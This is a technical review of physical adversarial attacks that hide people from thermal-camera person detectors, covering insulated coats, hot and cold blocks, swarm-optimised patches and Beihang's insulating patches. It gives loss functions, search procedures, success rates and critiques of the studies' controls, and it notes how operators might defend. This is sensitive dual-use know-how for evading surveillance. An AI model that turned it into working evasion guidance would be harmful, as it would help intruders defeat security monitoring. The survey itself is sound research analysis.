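The pattern consists of identical insulating squares, which look black in a thermal image. The computer can't change their shade or size during the search, only where each one sits and which way it points. In every round it places the squares on the coat, draws the figure from a random direction at a simulated distance of 2.5 to 5 metres, and pastes it into a Californian street scene from the FLIR dataset. It also shifts and turns the squares slightly and varies the greys at random, because cloth moves on a walking person and insulation warms up. Then it runs the detector and calculates

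$$L_{\text{det}} = \max_{j\in\mathcal{J}} f_{\text{obj}}^{(j)}(I,\theta)$$

where $I$ is the finished image, $\theta$ stands for the detector's weights, $f_{\text{obj}}^{(j)}$ is the objectness score of box $j$, and $\mathcal{J}$ is the set of boxes that overlap the figure by more than a set amount. A detector usually proposes several boxes for one person, and a single confident one is enough to raise an alarm. Taking the maximum makes the computer work on whichever box is currently the most confident.

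To improve the pattern, the computer has to know how the score would change if a square moved. If $z$ stands for the positions and angles of the squares and $P$ for the surface of the coat, the answer is a product of three parts:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{det}}}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{det}}}{\partial I}\cdot\frac{\partial I}{\partial P}\cdot\frac{\partial P}{\partial z}$$

From left to right, these are the effect of each pixel on the score, the effect of the coat's surface on each pixel, and the effect of moving a square on the surface. Calculating the second requires drawing software that can be run backwards in this way. Zhu and colleagues point out that such software was not available for an earlier attack on ordinary cameras, which required training a separate network to imitate the drawing.

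A second term keeps the squares apart:

$$L = L_{\text{det}} + \lambda L_{\text{dist}},\qquad L_{\text{dist}} = \max(-\bar{d},\,-d)$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between the centres of all pairs of squares, and $\lambda$ sets how much the term counts. Spreading the squares lowers $L$ only until $\bar{d}$ reaches the limit $d$. The team added the term to make the coat practical, but it also raised the simulated success rate from 72.66 to 86.38 per cent. A restriction can't improve the best possible arrangement, so the search without it must have ended on a poor one, perhaps with overlapping squares. When $\lambda$ was ten times its best value, the rate fell to 76.61 per cent.

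The team seems to have chosen this weight, and the number and size of the squares, by their success on the same test images that gave the headline figure of 86.38 per cent, which would make the simulated result slightly too favourable. But the pattern did nearly as well when the team repeated the simulation with street images from the Korean KAIST dataset and a newer FLIR collection, fine-tuning the detector on each. It scored 83.27 and 85.58 per cent, while the random control stayed between 36 and 39 per cent.

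### Eight volunteers turning on the spot

In the main trial, a fixed FLIR T630sc thermal camera filmed volunteers from 3, 5 or 7 metres away as they turned on the spot at a constant speed. The same people wore the optimised coat, a coat with the same number of squares in random places, and ordinary clothes. The team recorded 100 videos, half indoors and half outdoors, took three images per second from them and marked the people in all 6,000 images by hand. A box counted as a detection only if YOLOv9 scored it above 0.7.

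| Clothing | Simulation | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised pattern | 86.38% | 80.11% | 76.85% |
| Random pattern | 38.19% | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Ordinary clothing | 4.65% | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Optimised minus random | 48.19 points | 53.58 points | 53.82 points |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower outdoor figure to the more complex surroundings. Both insulated coats lost a little over 3 points outdoors, and the difference between them, shown in the last row, barely changed. This suggests a narrower explanation, that outdoor conditions weakened the insulation without reducing the benefit of the arrangement.

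As in 2022, the optimised coat's advantage over the random control was larger in front of a real camera than in simulation. The random coat lost 30 to 40 per cent of its simulated success, while the optimised one lost 7 to 11 per cent.

The random coat is an imperfect control. The team tried to keep the optimised squares apart, but randomly placed squares can overlap, so the random coat may have insulated a smaller area. Overlap can't explain much of the gap, because an optimised pattern with only a third as many squares still reached 50.32 per cent in simulation, more than the full random pattern. A larger uncertainty is that the team apparently sewed only one random coat, and another random arrangement might have done better or worse by an unknown amount.

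Zhu and colleagues also don't fully report who wore what. Filming eight volunteers separately in three outfits at three distances, indoors and outdoors, would produce 144 videos, but the team recorded 100. Either some videos showed several people or some volunteers skipped some combinations. The paper gives no results for individual volunteers, so readers can't check whether the coat worked equally well on all eight.

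### Angle and distance

The volunteers stood 5 metres from the camera, and the team scored 100 images from each of 11 directions around the body. The attack succeeded in more than 77 per cent of images from every direction. The rate was lower from the side than from the front or back, but with 100 images a rate near 80 per cent can vary by about 4 points either way by chance, so a small difference between two directions means little. The detector did not consistently find the wearer from any direction, a result that a board or a printed chest patch can't achieve.

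In the distance test, volunteers faced the camera, one of the coat's best angles, at eight distances from 3 to 10 metres. The success rate stayed above 78 per cent up to 8 metres and then fell quickly. The pattern blurs with distance, and the simulation may also have contributed to the fall, because it included no views from more than 5 metres away when the computer was choosing the arrangement. The main trial's average over 3, 5 and 7 metres therefore covers only distances at which the coat works.

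The 8-metre limit was also measured with only one camera and lens. Detection depends on how many pixels the person fills, and a narrow-angle lens can make someone at 40 metres as large in the image as a wide-angle lens does at 8. In principle, the coat could therefore fool a long-lens camera on a guard tower as easily as one in a doorway, but the study did not test this. Another group reported in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) that its heated clothing hid people at up to 30 metres, and from infrared detectors at greater distances. That group relied on example images and made its pattern differently, so the two distances aren't directly comparable.

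### Weather, heat and hours of wear

The team also tested the coat with another FLIR camera, the T560, taking 1,200 images in each setting. The coat's success rate was 78.08 per cent in sunshine, 75.83 under cloud and 74.58 in fog. It was 76.25 per cent on a city road, 77.17 on a hillside and 75.08 by a river. These figures are close to the outdoor result of the main trial, which is mild evidence that the coat doesn't depend on one camera model. The evidence covers only one manufacturer, because FLIR also made the camera that took the street images, and the group used a T560 again in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026).

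None of these tests included a control. This matters most for the weather tests, because weather could change how well the detector finds anybody. If YOLOv9 also missed more people in ordinary coats in fog, a larger share of the coat's 74.58 per cent would be misses that the coat didn't cause. Fog a few metres deep also absorbs little radiation at these wavelengths, so the test provides little evidence about fog between a mast and a fence.

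Hot air is a more serious problem for the coat because the pattern exists only while the insulated areas are cooler than the rest. If the outer cloth on a cool day is at 30 °C over bare lining and 20 °C over the insulation, the radiation emitted by the two areas differs by about 57 watts per square metre, assuming an emissivity of 0.95. If the temperatures on a hot day are 33 and 31 °C, the difference is only about 12 watts per square metre. A camera that adjusts its grey scale to the scene would recover some of this contrast but also increase the noise. Zhu and colleagues describe the fading above 30 °C but give no success rate for it, and their street images from Californian winters and springs include few days that hot.

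The Tsinghua researchers write that the pattern shows through the cloth because infrared imaging can penetrate clothing. This is doubtful, since most cloth blocks radiation between 8 and 14 micrometres. More probably, the insulation keeps body heat from reaching the cloth in front of it, and the camera records the cooler patches on the outside of the coat. Thin synthetic cloth may also let a little radiation through.

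Five hours of wear reduced the success rate from 83.17 to 77.83 per cent. Most of the loss came after the second hour, when the rate was still 82.00 per cent. The insulation may have warmed or slipped, or the wearer's heat may have changed, and the test can't separate these causes. The loss hardly matters for an intruder. The test shows that a coat without batteries stays effective for five hours, which would be difficult for the heated designs.

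### Crossed arms

The computer designed the coat on a figure with hanging arms, and it works best in that position. When a volunteer stood with arms hanging, the detector missed them in 81.06 per cent of images. The rate was 76.85 per cent with arms lifted, 73.22 with arms spread and 60.79 with arms crossed. Sitting lowered all four rates, and the rate with arms crossed fell to 56.19 per cent. Again there was no control, so it is unclear how often the detector misses someone sitting with crossed arms in an ordinary coat.

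Crossed arms cover much of the pattern on the chest, and Zhu and colleagues list severe occlusion among the method's limits. People cross their arms when they are cold, which is when the insulation works best. A rucksack, a rifle sling or a low wall would also hide part of the pattern, but it would hide part of the person too. The team did not measure any of these effects or report separate figures for walking, running or crouching.

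### Nine other detectors

The results so far come from a white-box attack on YOLOv9. The team also tested the coat on nine detectors that were not used to optimise it. They compared the pattern optimised against YOLOv9 alone with an ensemble pattern optimised against YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR together. The table gives the success rates in simulation.

| Detector | Optimised against YOLOv9 alone | Optimised against the ensemble |
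|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7 | 53.96% | 78.13% |
| YOLOv8 | 58.36% | 80.28% |
| YOLOv11 | 50.28% | 76.01% |
| Mask R-CNN | 43.36% | 72.57% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 40.06% | 70.35% |
| DETR | 29.75% | 81.03% |
| DINO | 26.27% | 70.49% |
| DDQ | 27.51% | 75.20% |
| DAB-DETR | 30.83% | 73.42% |

The ensemble helped most against the detectors where the single-model pattern was weakest, and that pattern was weakest against the four transformer-based detectors. DINO, a later relative of DETR, was the hardest of these to fool in simulation, and the ensemble raised the success rate against it from 18.55 to 57.29 per cent. In the physical trial, the ensemble coat succeeded against YOLOv8 in 68.33 per cent of images, up from 50.11 for the single-model coat, and against Mask R-CNN in 68.04 per cent, up from 39.22.

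These figures need to be compared with a random control, but the team gives one only for YOLOv9. Randomly placed squares fooled YOLOv9 in about a quarter of the physical images. If they fooled DINO as often, the coat optimised against YOLOv9 alone did no better against DINO than random squares, and optimisation would account for roughly 30 of the ensemble coat's 57 points.

The nine detectors were also similar to models in the ensemble. YOLOv7, YOLOv8 and YOLOv11 belong to the same family as YOLOv9, Mask R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN extend Faster R-CNN, and the remaining four share the basic design of Deformable DETR. An attacker who knows roughly what kind of network a site uses could therefore expect similar results, but could not rely on them against a detector of a different design or one trained on the site owner's footage. The weather, posture and wear tests all used the single-model coat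 against YOLOv9, so nobody has measured how well the clothing works against an unfamiliar detector when the wearer is in an awkward posture.

### What a lower threshold would do

All the physical figures above use a threshold of 0.7, but Zhu and colleagues also calculated the success rate in simulation at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. The rate can only rise with the threshold, so the comparison with the controls is more informative than the rise itself. The optimised pattern stayed clearly ahead of the random pattern and ordinary clothing at every threshold, so its arrangement lowers scores across the whole range, at least in simulation.

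The team defends its confidence threshold of 0.7 partly by citing a typical threshold of 0.75 in *YOLOv9* (2024), the paper that introduced the detector. They may have misread it, because the 75 in that paper's main results refers to the minimum overlap of 0.75 between the predicted and true boxes for a prediction to count as correct, not to confidence. The team also argues that other attack papers use 0.6 or 0.7, which is true, but matching them makes results comparable and is weak evidence of what operators choose. The default confidence threshold in Ultralytics' widely used YOLO software is 0.25.

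An operator can't just copy that default, because a low threshold causes more false alarms. A camera that analyses three images a second analyses 259,200 a day. If a threshold of 0.7 produced one false box in 100,000 images, the guard would have two or three false alarms a day. If 0.3 produced one in 1,000, there would be about 260, and the guard would soon stop looking. These rates are invented, and a real site would have to measure its own on film of its fence. A quiet perimeter at night, where any person is unexpected, can use a much lower threshold than a street full of pedestrians. Lowering the threshold would also be easier to try than the retraining and filtering defences that the team tested, none of which cut the simulated success rate by more than 11.28 points.

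The sweep doesn't show how the real coat performs at a threshold of 0.3. The team reports the physical trial only at 0.7 and gives no AP for it, so Yong and colleagues' objection to attacks that work only at high thresholds remains open for this coat. Zhu and colleagues could settle it by rescoring their existing 6,000 images at lower thresholds.

### From single images to an alarm

The average video lasted 20 seconds and supplied 60 images. At the indoor success rate, YOLOv9 found the wearer in about 12 of the 60, compared with about 56 for someone in ordinary clothes. If every detection raised an alarm, the coat would have failed within seconds. Whether it succeeds in practice depends on how the system combines detections over time. Most systems do this with a tracker, software that links detections in successive frames into the path of one object.

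Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, studied attacks on the ordinary cameras of self-driving cars. A typical tracker keeps following an object that the detector has lost, and deletes it only after a fixed number of frames without a detection. The recommended setting is 60 frames at 30 frames a second, so an attack would have to succeed for two seconds without a break. They conclude that this needs a success rate of more than 98 per cent per frame. Even at 98 per cent, if misses were independent, 60 in a row would happen only about 30 per cent of the time. The Tsinghua coat's rate of 77 to 80 per cent is far too low to make a tracker lose a person it is already following.

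However, an intruder usually starts outside the picture, and in that case the same tracking software helps the intruder. To filter out false boxes, the tracker begins a new path only after several detections in a row, six frames with the settings Jia and colleagues describe. If the detector found the wearer in one frame out of five at random, six in a row would almost never happen. Real detections are unlikely to be random, though, because the posture or angle that exposes a person lasts longer than one frame. Six frames take a fifth of a second at 30 frames a second, but the Tsinghua team kept one image every third of a second, so its published figures can't show how often such a run occurred.

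## Warm and cold blocks worn on the body

The Tsinghua designs are all white-box attacks, optimised with access to the detector's weights. A group at Wuhan University, and later Chengyin Hu and several co-authors, used only the detector's scores. Their patterns consist of ready-made warming and cooling patches that the wearer hides under ordinary clothes. By 2026 the success rate in physical trials had risen above 90 per cent. None of these trials reports a comparison with randomly placed patches or plain clothing, so it is hard to tell how much of that rate is due to the patterns.

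### Pastes under clothing

Wuhan University developed the attack in *HOTCOLD Block* with the University of Tokyo, Japan's National Institute of Informatics and ETH Zurich. In a thermal image, a warming paste appears as an even, almost white patch and a cooling paste as an even, dark one. A second garment worn over the pastes hides them from the naked eye and, the team reports, hardly changes the thermal image.

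An even patch can't carry a texture, so the computer varies only its size, shape and position. It builds each block from a small grid of cells that it can switch on or off, and it minimises

$$L = V_{\text{obj}} + \lambda\,\max(0,\Delta A)$$

where $V_{\text{obj}}$ is the objectness score for the person, $\Delta A$ is the change in the area covered since the previous attempt, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search avoids larger blocks.

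The attack targeted YOLOv5, fine-tuned on a newer version of the FLIR street images. The team compared its blocks with two controls, one with randomly placed blocks and one with randomly placed blocks that a person kept from overlapping. The second is the fairer comparison because overlapping blocks cover less of the body. The table gives the digital results at the setting the team used for most of its other tests.

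| Blocks | AP | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Random, without overlap | 74.7% | 23.9% |
| Random | 83.7% | 17.8% |

The search therefore raised the attack success rate (ASR) by about 17 points over the fairer control. Placement hardly mattered once the blocks covered enough of the body. With the most and largest blocks tested, the advantage shrank to 1.5 points, with the optimised arrangement reaching 89.9 per cent and the non-overlapping random one 88.4 per cent.

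The physical trial used only 112 images, taken at one frame per second from eight videos. The team filmed the videos with a phone-attached thermal camera that has about one seventeenth as many pixels as the camera used for the FLIR images. The attack succeeded in 95.7 per cent of cases at 1 metre and 96.6 per cent at 2 metres, but in only 36.0 per cent at 3 metres and 31.0 per cent at 4 metres. The team attributes the drop to the camera's low resolution, which deforms the blocks at a distance. The near results also need a control, because at 1 metre such a camera captures only part of an adult and the detector was trained on pedestrians in the street, so it might have missed someone without any pastes. The team acknowledges that the blocks work from only one direction.

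### The coat in the newspapers

In late 2022, several newspapers described InvisDefense, an "invisibility" coat from Wuhan University. The South China Morning Post's *How Chinese students came up with an 'invisibility cloak'* reports the team's main claims that a printed pattern blinds cameras by day and that the coat sends out unusual heat signals at night. Vice's *Chinese students invent invisibility cloak* credits the coat to four graduate students and says thermal devices inside it produce the night effect.

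According to The Independent, Professor Wang Zheng oversaw the invention, the doctoral student Wei Hui created the algorithm behind the pattern, and a paper describing the technology was due at the AAAI conference in 2023. That paper is very probably *HOTCOLD Block*, which appeared at the conference with Wei as first author and Wang as corresponding author. It supports at most half of the story, because its experiments concern only heat and include neither a printed camouflage pattern nor a finished coat.

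### Searching with the scores alone

The Wuhan team used particle swarm optimisation, a method that needs no knowledge of the network's interior. Chengyin Hu and co-authors later used it for most of their attacks. It works as follows:

1. The computer draws a set of random candidate patterns, called particles. Each is a list of numbers, such as the positions and shapes of the blocks.
2. It pastes each candidate into an image of a person, runs the detector and notes the score.
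3. Each particle remembers the best pattern it has tried so far, and the whole swarm remembers the best pattern that any particle has tried.
4. Each particle moves, partly in its previous direction, partly towards its own best pattern and partly towards the swarm's.
5. The computer repeats the scoring and moving until the person's score falls below the threshold or the budget runs out.

The movement follows a simple rule. If $x$ is a particle's position, $v$ its velocity, $p$ its own best position and $g$ the swarm's best, then

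$$v_{\text{new}} = \omega v + c_1 r_1\,(p - x) + c_2 r_2\,(g - x),\qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + v_{\text{new}}$$

In *Adversarial Infrared Curves*, Hu and Shi (2023) set $\omega$ to 0.9, $c_1 r_1$ to 0.8 and $c_2 r_2$ to 0.7. Suppose one number in the list gives a block's position across the body on a scale from 0 to 100. A particle is at 40 and moving by 5 per round, its own best position is 45, and the swarm's best is 60. Its new velocity is 4.5 + 4 + 14 = 22.5, which moves it to 62.5, just past the swarm's best.

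The rule uses only how well each position worked, not why, so it can handle on-off choices that a gradient-based method could not. It may not find the best pattern. The usual version draws new random values for $r_1$ and $r_2$ in every round, which makes the particles explore more widely, but Hu and co-authors fix both at 0.5.

*Adversarial Infrared Blocks* uses a related method, differential evolution. To make a new candidate, the algorithm adds half the difference between two existing patterns to a third, then mixes the result with a parent pattern. It keeps the candidate only if the detector gives it a lower score than the parent.

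### What a query costs

A query is one run of the detector on one image. Against YOLOv3, the infrared blocks needed an average of 473 queries per image, and Hu and Shi's curves needed 68. A few hundred queries take seconds on the researchers' own graphics card. Against a surveillance system that somebody else operates, an attacker would have to put a new pattern in front of the camera for each query and somehow read the confidence score, which outsiders can't see. All of these teams queried detectors they had trained themselves. Their attacks are black-box in the sense that the search doesn't use the detector's weights, but nobody has run one against a system in service.

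An attacker without access to the detector's scores has to rely on transfer from another detector, which was weak in the digital tests. Hu and Shi tested five other detectors on images in which their curves had already fooled YOLOv3. Between 22.89 and 29.70 per cent of these images fooled each of the four convolutional detectors, and 3.85 per cent fooled the transformer DETR. These rates overstate how well the attack transfers, because the test excluded images on which it had failed against YOLOv3.

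The query counts also show that the computer searched separately for a pattern for each image in the early tests. Hu and Shi's digital success rate of 94.8 per cent is therefore the share of images for which the search found some pair of curves that worked. It does not measure how well a single pattern would work across the hundreds of frames a camera records as a person walks past.

### Blocks seen from several sides

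Hu's co-authors on the block study included researchers at the Chinese Academy of Military Science in Beijing. They put hot and cold blocks on the front, sides and back of the wearer to address the weakness that the Wuhan team had admitted.

In the digital control, at the setting chosen for the physical trial, the optimised blocks had an ASR of 49.2 per cent against YOLOv3, only slightly above the 44.6 per cent for random blocks. Average precision (AP) differed more, at 39.8 per cent with optimised blocks and 57.4 per cent with random ones. The search therefore lowered the detector's scores but pushed few additional people below the threshold.

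In the physical trial, the team filmed from four distances between 3.8 and 8.6 metres and from seven directions between 0 and 180 degrees. The attack succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time in 21 of the 28 combinations, and 40.8 per cent in the worst. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* does not report the number of wearers or images, or any physical result for random blocks.

These rates depend heavily on the threshold. At 8.6 metres and 120 degrees, for example, the ASR was 86.4 per cent, yet the AP was 100 per cent. This is possible only if the detector drew a correct box around every person and ranked all of those boxes above its false ones, but scored most of them below the threshold. With a lower threshold, the operator would have seen everybody. At 3.8 metres, where the ASR was 100 per cent from every direction, the AP still ranged from 23.3 to 65.9 per cent.

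The attack also worked better in front of a real camera than in simulation, unlike in the Tsinghua trials. Averaged over the four distances, blocks facing the camera succeeded 93.0 per cent of the time, nearly twice the digital rate. A likely reason is that the detector was trained on images from one FLIR camera on Californian streets, while the trial used a camera from another maker, Fotric. If the unfamiliar images already lowered the detector's confidence, a modest disturbance would be enough to hide a person, and the detector would miss some people even without blocks. The team could have tested this by filming the same volunteers in ordinary clothes.

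### Curves, lines and ellipses

The next two attacks used only cold patches. Hu and Shi arranged them along two smooth curves and filmed from seven distances between 4.8 and 8.4 metres. The average ASR against YOLOv3 was 67.2 per cent, but the rate varied erratically with distance. It was 58.4 per cent at 4.8 metres, 28.3 at 5.4 and 100 at 7.8. Blurring can't explain why the attack worked better from further away, so the wearer's posture or the filming conditions at each distance probably mattered as much as the curves.

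Tiliwalidi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Infrared Geometry*, replaced the curves with two lines, a triangle or an ellipse. In digital tests the ellipse fooled YOLOv3 in every image after an average of 2.6 queries. Because the swarm optimisation starts with random candidates, this means two or three random ellipses were usually enough and the optimisation contributed almost nothing. Shade also mattered little. An ellipse in the grey closest to the pedestrians' own still succeeded in 80.0 per cent of images, perhaps because it wiped out detail on the torso.

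The ellipse also did best in the physical trial, which used a low-resolution FLIR One thermal camera at distances of 2 to 6 metres. It averaged 96.2 per cent, compared with 61.1 for the lines and 61.2 for the triangle. But it used more cold patches than either of them, and the trial did not include a plain cold patch of equal area in a different shape. Oddly, adding a triangle to the ellipse lowered the average to 46.6 per cent, which is another hint that something besides the pattern changed between filming sessions.

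### One pattern for everybody

*Thermal Topology Collapse*, by Hu and co-authors at the China University of Petroleum in Karamay and three other universities, describes the Universal Physical Patch Attack (UPPA), which searches for one pattern that works on everyone instead of a new pattern for each image. Like the Tsinghua bulb study, it scores each candidate pattern by the detector's average confidence over all the images and over random transformations of each, which imitate folds in the cloth, changes of scale and camera noise. Because every candidate is tested on every image, the search takes tens of thousands of queries, but the attacker runs it only once. Unlike the bulb study, UPPA does not need the detector's weights.

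The pattern is a set of cold blocks with curved edges. Each edge is a quadratic Bézier curve, a standard tool in computer drawing:

$$B(t) = (1-t)^2P_0 + 2t(1-t)P_1 + t^2P_2,\qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The curve starts at $P_0$ and ends at $P_2$, while $P_1$ pulls the middle to one side. The computer calculates how far $P_1$ pulls each edge and which blocks to leave out, within limits that stop neighbouring edges from colliding.

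The team trained nine detectors on the FLIR images with tall pedestrians and tested the attack on five datasets, including LLVIP for night scenes, MFNet for complex backgrounds and M3FD for varied weather. The table gives the ASR in digital tests at a detector confidence threshold of 0.5, which is harder for the attacker than Tsinghua's 0.7.

| Detector | FLIR v1.3 | FLIR v2 | LLVIP | MFNet | M3FD |
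|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOF | 86.45% | 76.19% | 97.14% | 93.75% | 56.83% |
| YOLOv3 | 62.42% | 47.27% | 45.45% | 86.21% | 35.66% |
| RetinaNet | 44.30% | 45.24% | 50.42% | 52.90% | 20.44% |
| YOLOX | 42.14% | 77.16% | 53.47% | 87.02% | 77.85% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.91% | 94.78% | 91.49% | 94.92% | 83.74% |
| Mask R-CNN | 85.05% | 88.98% | 97.17% | 95.16% | 91.74% |
| Libra R-CNN | 75.00% | 80.29% | 80.19% | 84.52% | 63.64% |
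| Deformable DETR | 23.24% | 24.39% | 72.22% | 59.79% | 30.59% |
| DETR | 20.20% | 36.69% | 61.54% | 46.83% | 12.84% |
| Average | 58.75% | 63.44% | 72.12% | 77.90% | 52.59% |

Each figure in the table comes from a different pattern, because the team ran a new search for each pair of detector and dataset. "Universal" here means one pattern for all the people in one dataset. In a separate test closer to the ordinary meaning of the word, the team applied the pattern optimised on FLIR v1.3 against YOLOv3, unchanged, to the other four datasets. It reached between 34.27 and 77.01 per cent, only 1 to 9 points below the patterns optimised for each dataset, which is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on particular street scenes.

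The same test showed a weakness in the search. Against YOLOX on LLVIP, the borrowed pattern reached 94.29 per cent, while the pattern optimised for that task reached only 53.47. A search that works well should at least match a borrowed pattern, so the swarm evidently stopped far from the best solution in this case. The paper reports only one figure for each setting, so small differences elsewhere in it could be due to chance.

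For comparison, the team adapted earlier black-box attacks to search for a single shared pattern too. Across the five datasets, UPPA averaged 55.40 per cent against YOLOv3, about 10 points more than the Wuhan blocks, which came second.

### Behind the 92.59 per cent

In the physical trial, UPPA hid people from YOLOv3 with an attack success rate of 92.59 per cent. The team made the pattern from cold patches and filmed outdoors at seven distances with an InfiRay camera. Its pictures show the patches inside a transparent raincoat so that the layout is visible.

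| Distance | Images | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 m | 23 | 100.00% |
| 5.6 m | 31 | 100.00% |
| 6.0 m | 37 | 100.00% |
| 6.6 m | 33 | 96.77% |
| 7.2 m | 37 | 96.55% |
| 7.8 m | 34 | 87.10% |
| 8.4 m | 37 | 85.29% |

The team tested the pattern on 232 images. The rates in the table average about 95 per cent however they are weighted, slightly above the headline figure. The difference is harmless, but the team doesn't explain it. The team also doesn't state how many people wore the pattern, which way they faced or whether successive images came from the same few seconds of film. If most of the images show one volunteer, the results may not hold for other people.

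The larger problem is again the missing control. The same kind of pattern succeeded 62.42 per cent of the time in simulation and 92.59 per cent in front of the camera. This 30-point gain is hard to interpret without knowing how often YOLOv3 detects the same people, on the same camera, in the same raincoat without patches. *Thermal Topology Collapse* reports neither that figure nor a result for randomly arranged patches. The Tsinghua coat's success rate of about 80 per cent is lower, but it is much stronger evidence because that team also filmed volunteers in a random pattern and in ordinary clothes.

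The digital tests don't fill this gap. The team replaced the swarm with a random search and got 55.41 per cent, compared with 62.42 for the swarm. All the percentages for YOLOv3 on FLIR v1.3 in this comparison correspond to whole numbers of people out of 157, so the difference is apparently 98 people against 87. But a random search keeps the best of many random patterns, so it is still unknown how well a single random pattern, the control that the Tsinghua studies used, would do.

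### Smooth shapes and fine texture

Hu and co-authors attribute UPPA's results to the nature of thermal images. They argue that a pattern should use smooth, coarse shapes, which break up the continuous warm outline of a body, and that fine texture suits only visible light. The claim that smooth shapes are easier to produce in heat is well founded, but the paper does not test whether they also disrupt a detector more than fine texture does.

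The closest thing to such a test is Tsinghua's 2021 simulation, which gave the opposite result. The patch of pixel noise lowered AP by about 10 points more than the smooth warm spots did, so fine detail did more damage when the computer could paste it in perfectly.

Hu and co-authors compared blocks with straight edges, which reached 52.23 per cent, with blocks with Bézier edges, which reached 62.42 per cent, a difference of 16 people out of 157. Hu and Shi had found a similar pattern for single shapes, with 76.1 per cent for straight lines, 83.3 for a triangle, 94.8 for their curves and 97.2 for a circle. The circle also needed fewer queries than the curves. Rounder shapes seem to work better against person detectors, although neither study held the covered area constant.

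Other results are less favourable to curves. In UPPA's comparison of shared patterns, the square-edged Wuhan blocks beat Hu and Shi's smooth curves. Against vehicle detectors, Tiliwalidi and colleagues found an average ASR of 82.2 per cent for triangles and 50.4 for ellipses. The best shape may depend on which objects the detector is trained to find, since a car has more straight edges than a person.

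One experiment appears to show that simple curves beat more flexible ones, but it may have compared results from different datasets. Success dropped from 62.42 per cent to between 39.16 and 46.85 when the team gave each edge more control points. The lower percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of people out of 157, but they do out of 143, as do YOLOv3's results on M3FD. This suggests that the team tested the flexible curves on M3FD, where the simple curve reached only 35.66 per cent. If so, the flexible curves did better than the simple one.

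The paper also includes heat maps of the areas that influence YOLOv3's decision. These maps fade over the torso when the pattern is present, but any attack that lowers the score could do the same, whatever texture it uses.

### Convolutional and transformer detectors

In all five studies, DETR resisted the attack better than the convolutional detectors tested with it. The table shows the ASR in digital tests on FLIR images.

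| Attack | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HOTCOLD Block* | 40.1% | 49.4% | 22.6% | 4.5% |
| *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* | 49.2% | 45.1% | 78.8% | 32.1% |
| Hu and Shi, curves | 94.8% | 92.7% | 67.8% | 33.3% |
| Tiliwalidi and colleagues, ellipse | 100.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 58.6% |
| *Thermal Topology Collapse* | 62.4% | 89.9% | 44.3% | 20.2% |

The studies agree closely, but they are not fully independent. Hu is an author of four of them, and those four trained their detectors on all or part of the same set of 1,011 images. The usual explanation for transformers' resistance is that they weigh evidence from the whole image, so a disturbed torso counts for less. UPPA's results on other datasets suggest that this protection is limited. On LLVIP, the attack fooled DETR 61.54 per cent of the time and Deformable DETR 72.22 per cent, both higher rates than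 for YOLOv3, RetinaNet or YOLOX.

Hu and Shi's physical trial gave an even clearer exception. Every image taken at 7.8 metres that fooled YOLOv3 also fooled DETR, but among stored images only 3.85 per cent did. They attribute the difference to the plainer backgrounds in their own footage. DETR may equally have struggled to detect anyone at that distance with that camera, and again there is no footage of people without patches to show which explanation is right.

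UPPA reports, surprisingly, that patterns made against DETR also work well on convolutional networks. They hid 90.00 per cent of people from Mask R-CNN and 91.67 per cent from YOLOF, which correspond to 18 people out of 20 and 11 out of 12. All the percentages in this part of the table correspond to groups of 20 people or fewer, so the team seems to have counted only people whom the pattern had already hidden from DETR, and who were therefore easy to hide.

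DETR's resistance also depends on the attacker. The black-box searches in the table fooled it in 4.5 to 58.6 per cent of cases. Tsinghua's ensemble attack, optimised with full access to three networks including DETR's close relative Deformable DETR, reached 81.03 per cent in simulation. Replacing a convolutional detector with a transformer would give an operator better protection against patterns designed for the old detector, until an attacker included a transformer in the search.

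## Beihang's insulating patches on people and vehicles

Wei Xingxing's group at Beihang University removed the pattern from inside the patch, using insulating material that looks uniformly dark grey. A computer sets only the patch's outline and its position on the target. In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, presented at CVPR in 2023, the group claims an attack success rate (ASR) of more than 90 per cent in physical trials against both a pedestrian detector and a vehicle detector. The pedestrian trial reached that level in two of seven filmed conditions, and the vehicle figure comes from one video.

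### A mask instead of a pattern

The simulated attack replaces some pixels of a thermal image with the grey of the material:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x\odot(1-M) + \hat{x}\odot M$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\hat{x}$ is the grey value of the material, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask $M$ is a grid the size of the image, with 1 where the material covers the target and 0 elsewhere. The team measured $\hat{x}$ by filming aerogel on a real object, so they only need to find the mask. The mask determines both the shape and the position of the material, because each pixel on the target is either covered or not.

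The computer follows the slope of the detector's score, as in the Tsinghua studies, so during the search the mask may take values between 0 and 1. It minimises

$$L = \max_i s_i + \lambda_1 L_{\text{binary}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{agg}}$$

where $s_i$ is the confidence score of box $i$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the other two terms count. $L_{\text{binary}}$ keeps the covered area small and pushes the larger mask values towards 1. Without the last term, $L_{\text{agg}}$, the computer scatters the covered pixels over the body as separate grains, which nobody could reproduce in cloth and insulation.

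### Keeping the patch in one piece

The aggregation term, $L_{\text{agg}}$, borrows a measure from the study of networks that shows how closely a point's neighbours are connected to each other. Here the neighbours are the eight pixels around a given pixel $i$:

$$C_i = \frac{1}{56}\sum_{j=1}^{8} k_j\,\alpha_j$$

Here $k_j$ is the number of the other seven neighbours that touch neighbour $j$, which is two if $j$ is a corner pixel and four otherwise. The factor $\alpha_j$ is the mask value of neighbour $j$ multiplied by the average mask value of the neighbours it touches, so it is high only where covered pixels lie side by side. The 56 is 8 × 7. A pixel deep inside a patch scores 24/56 (0.43), one on a straight edge scores 0.21, and an isolated one scores 0.

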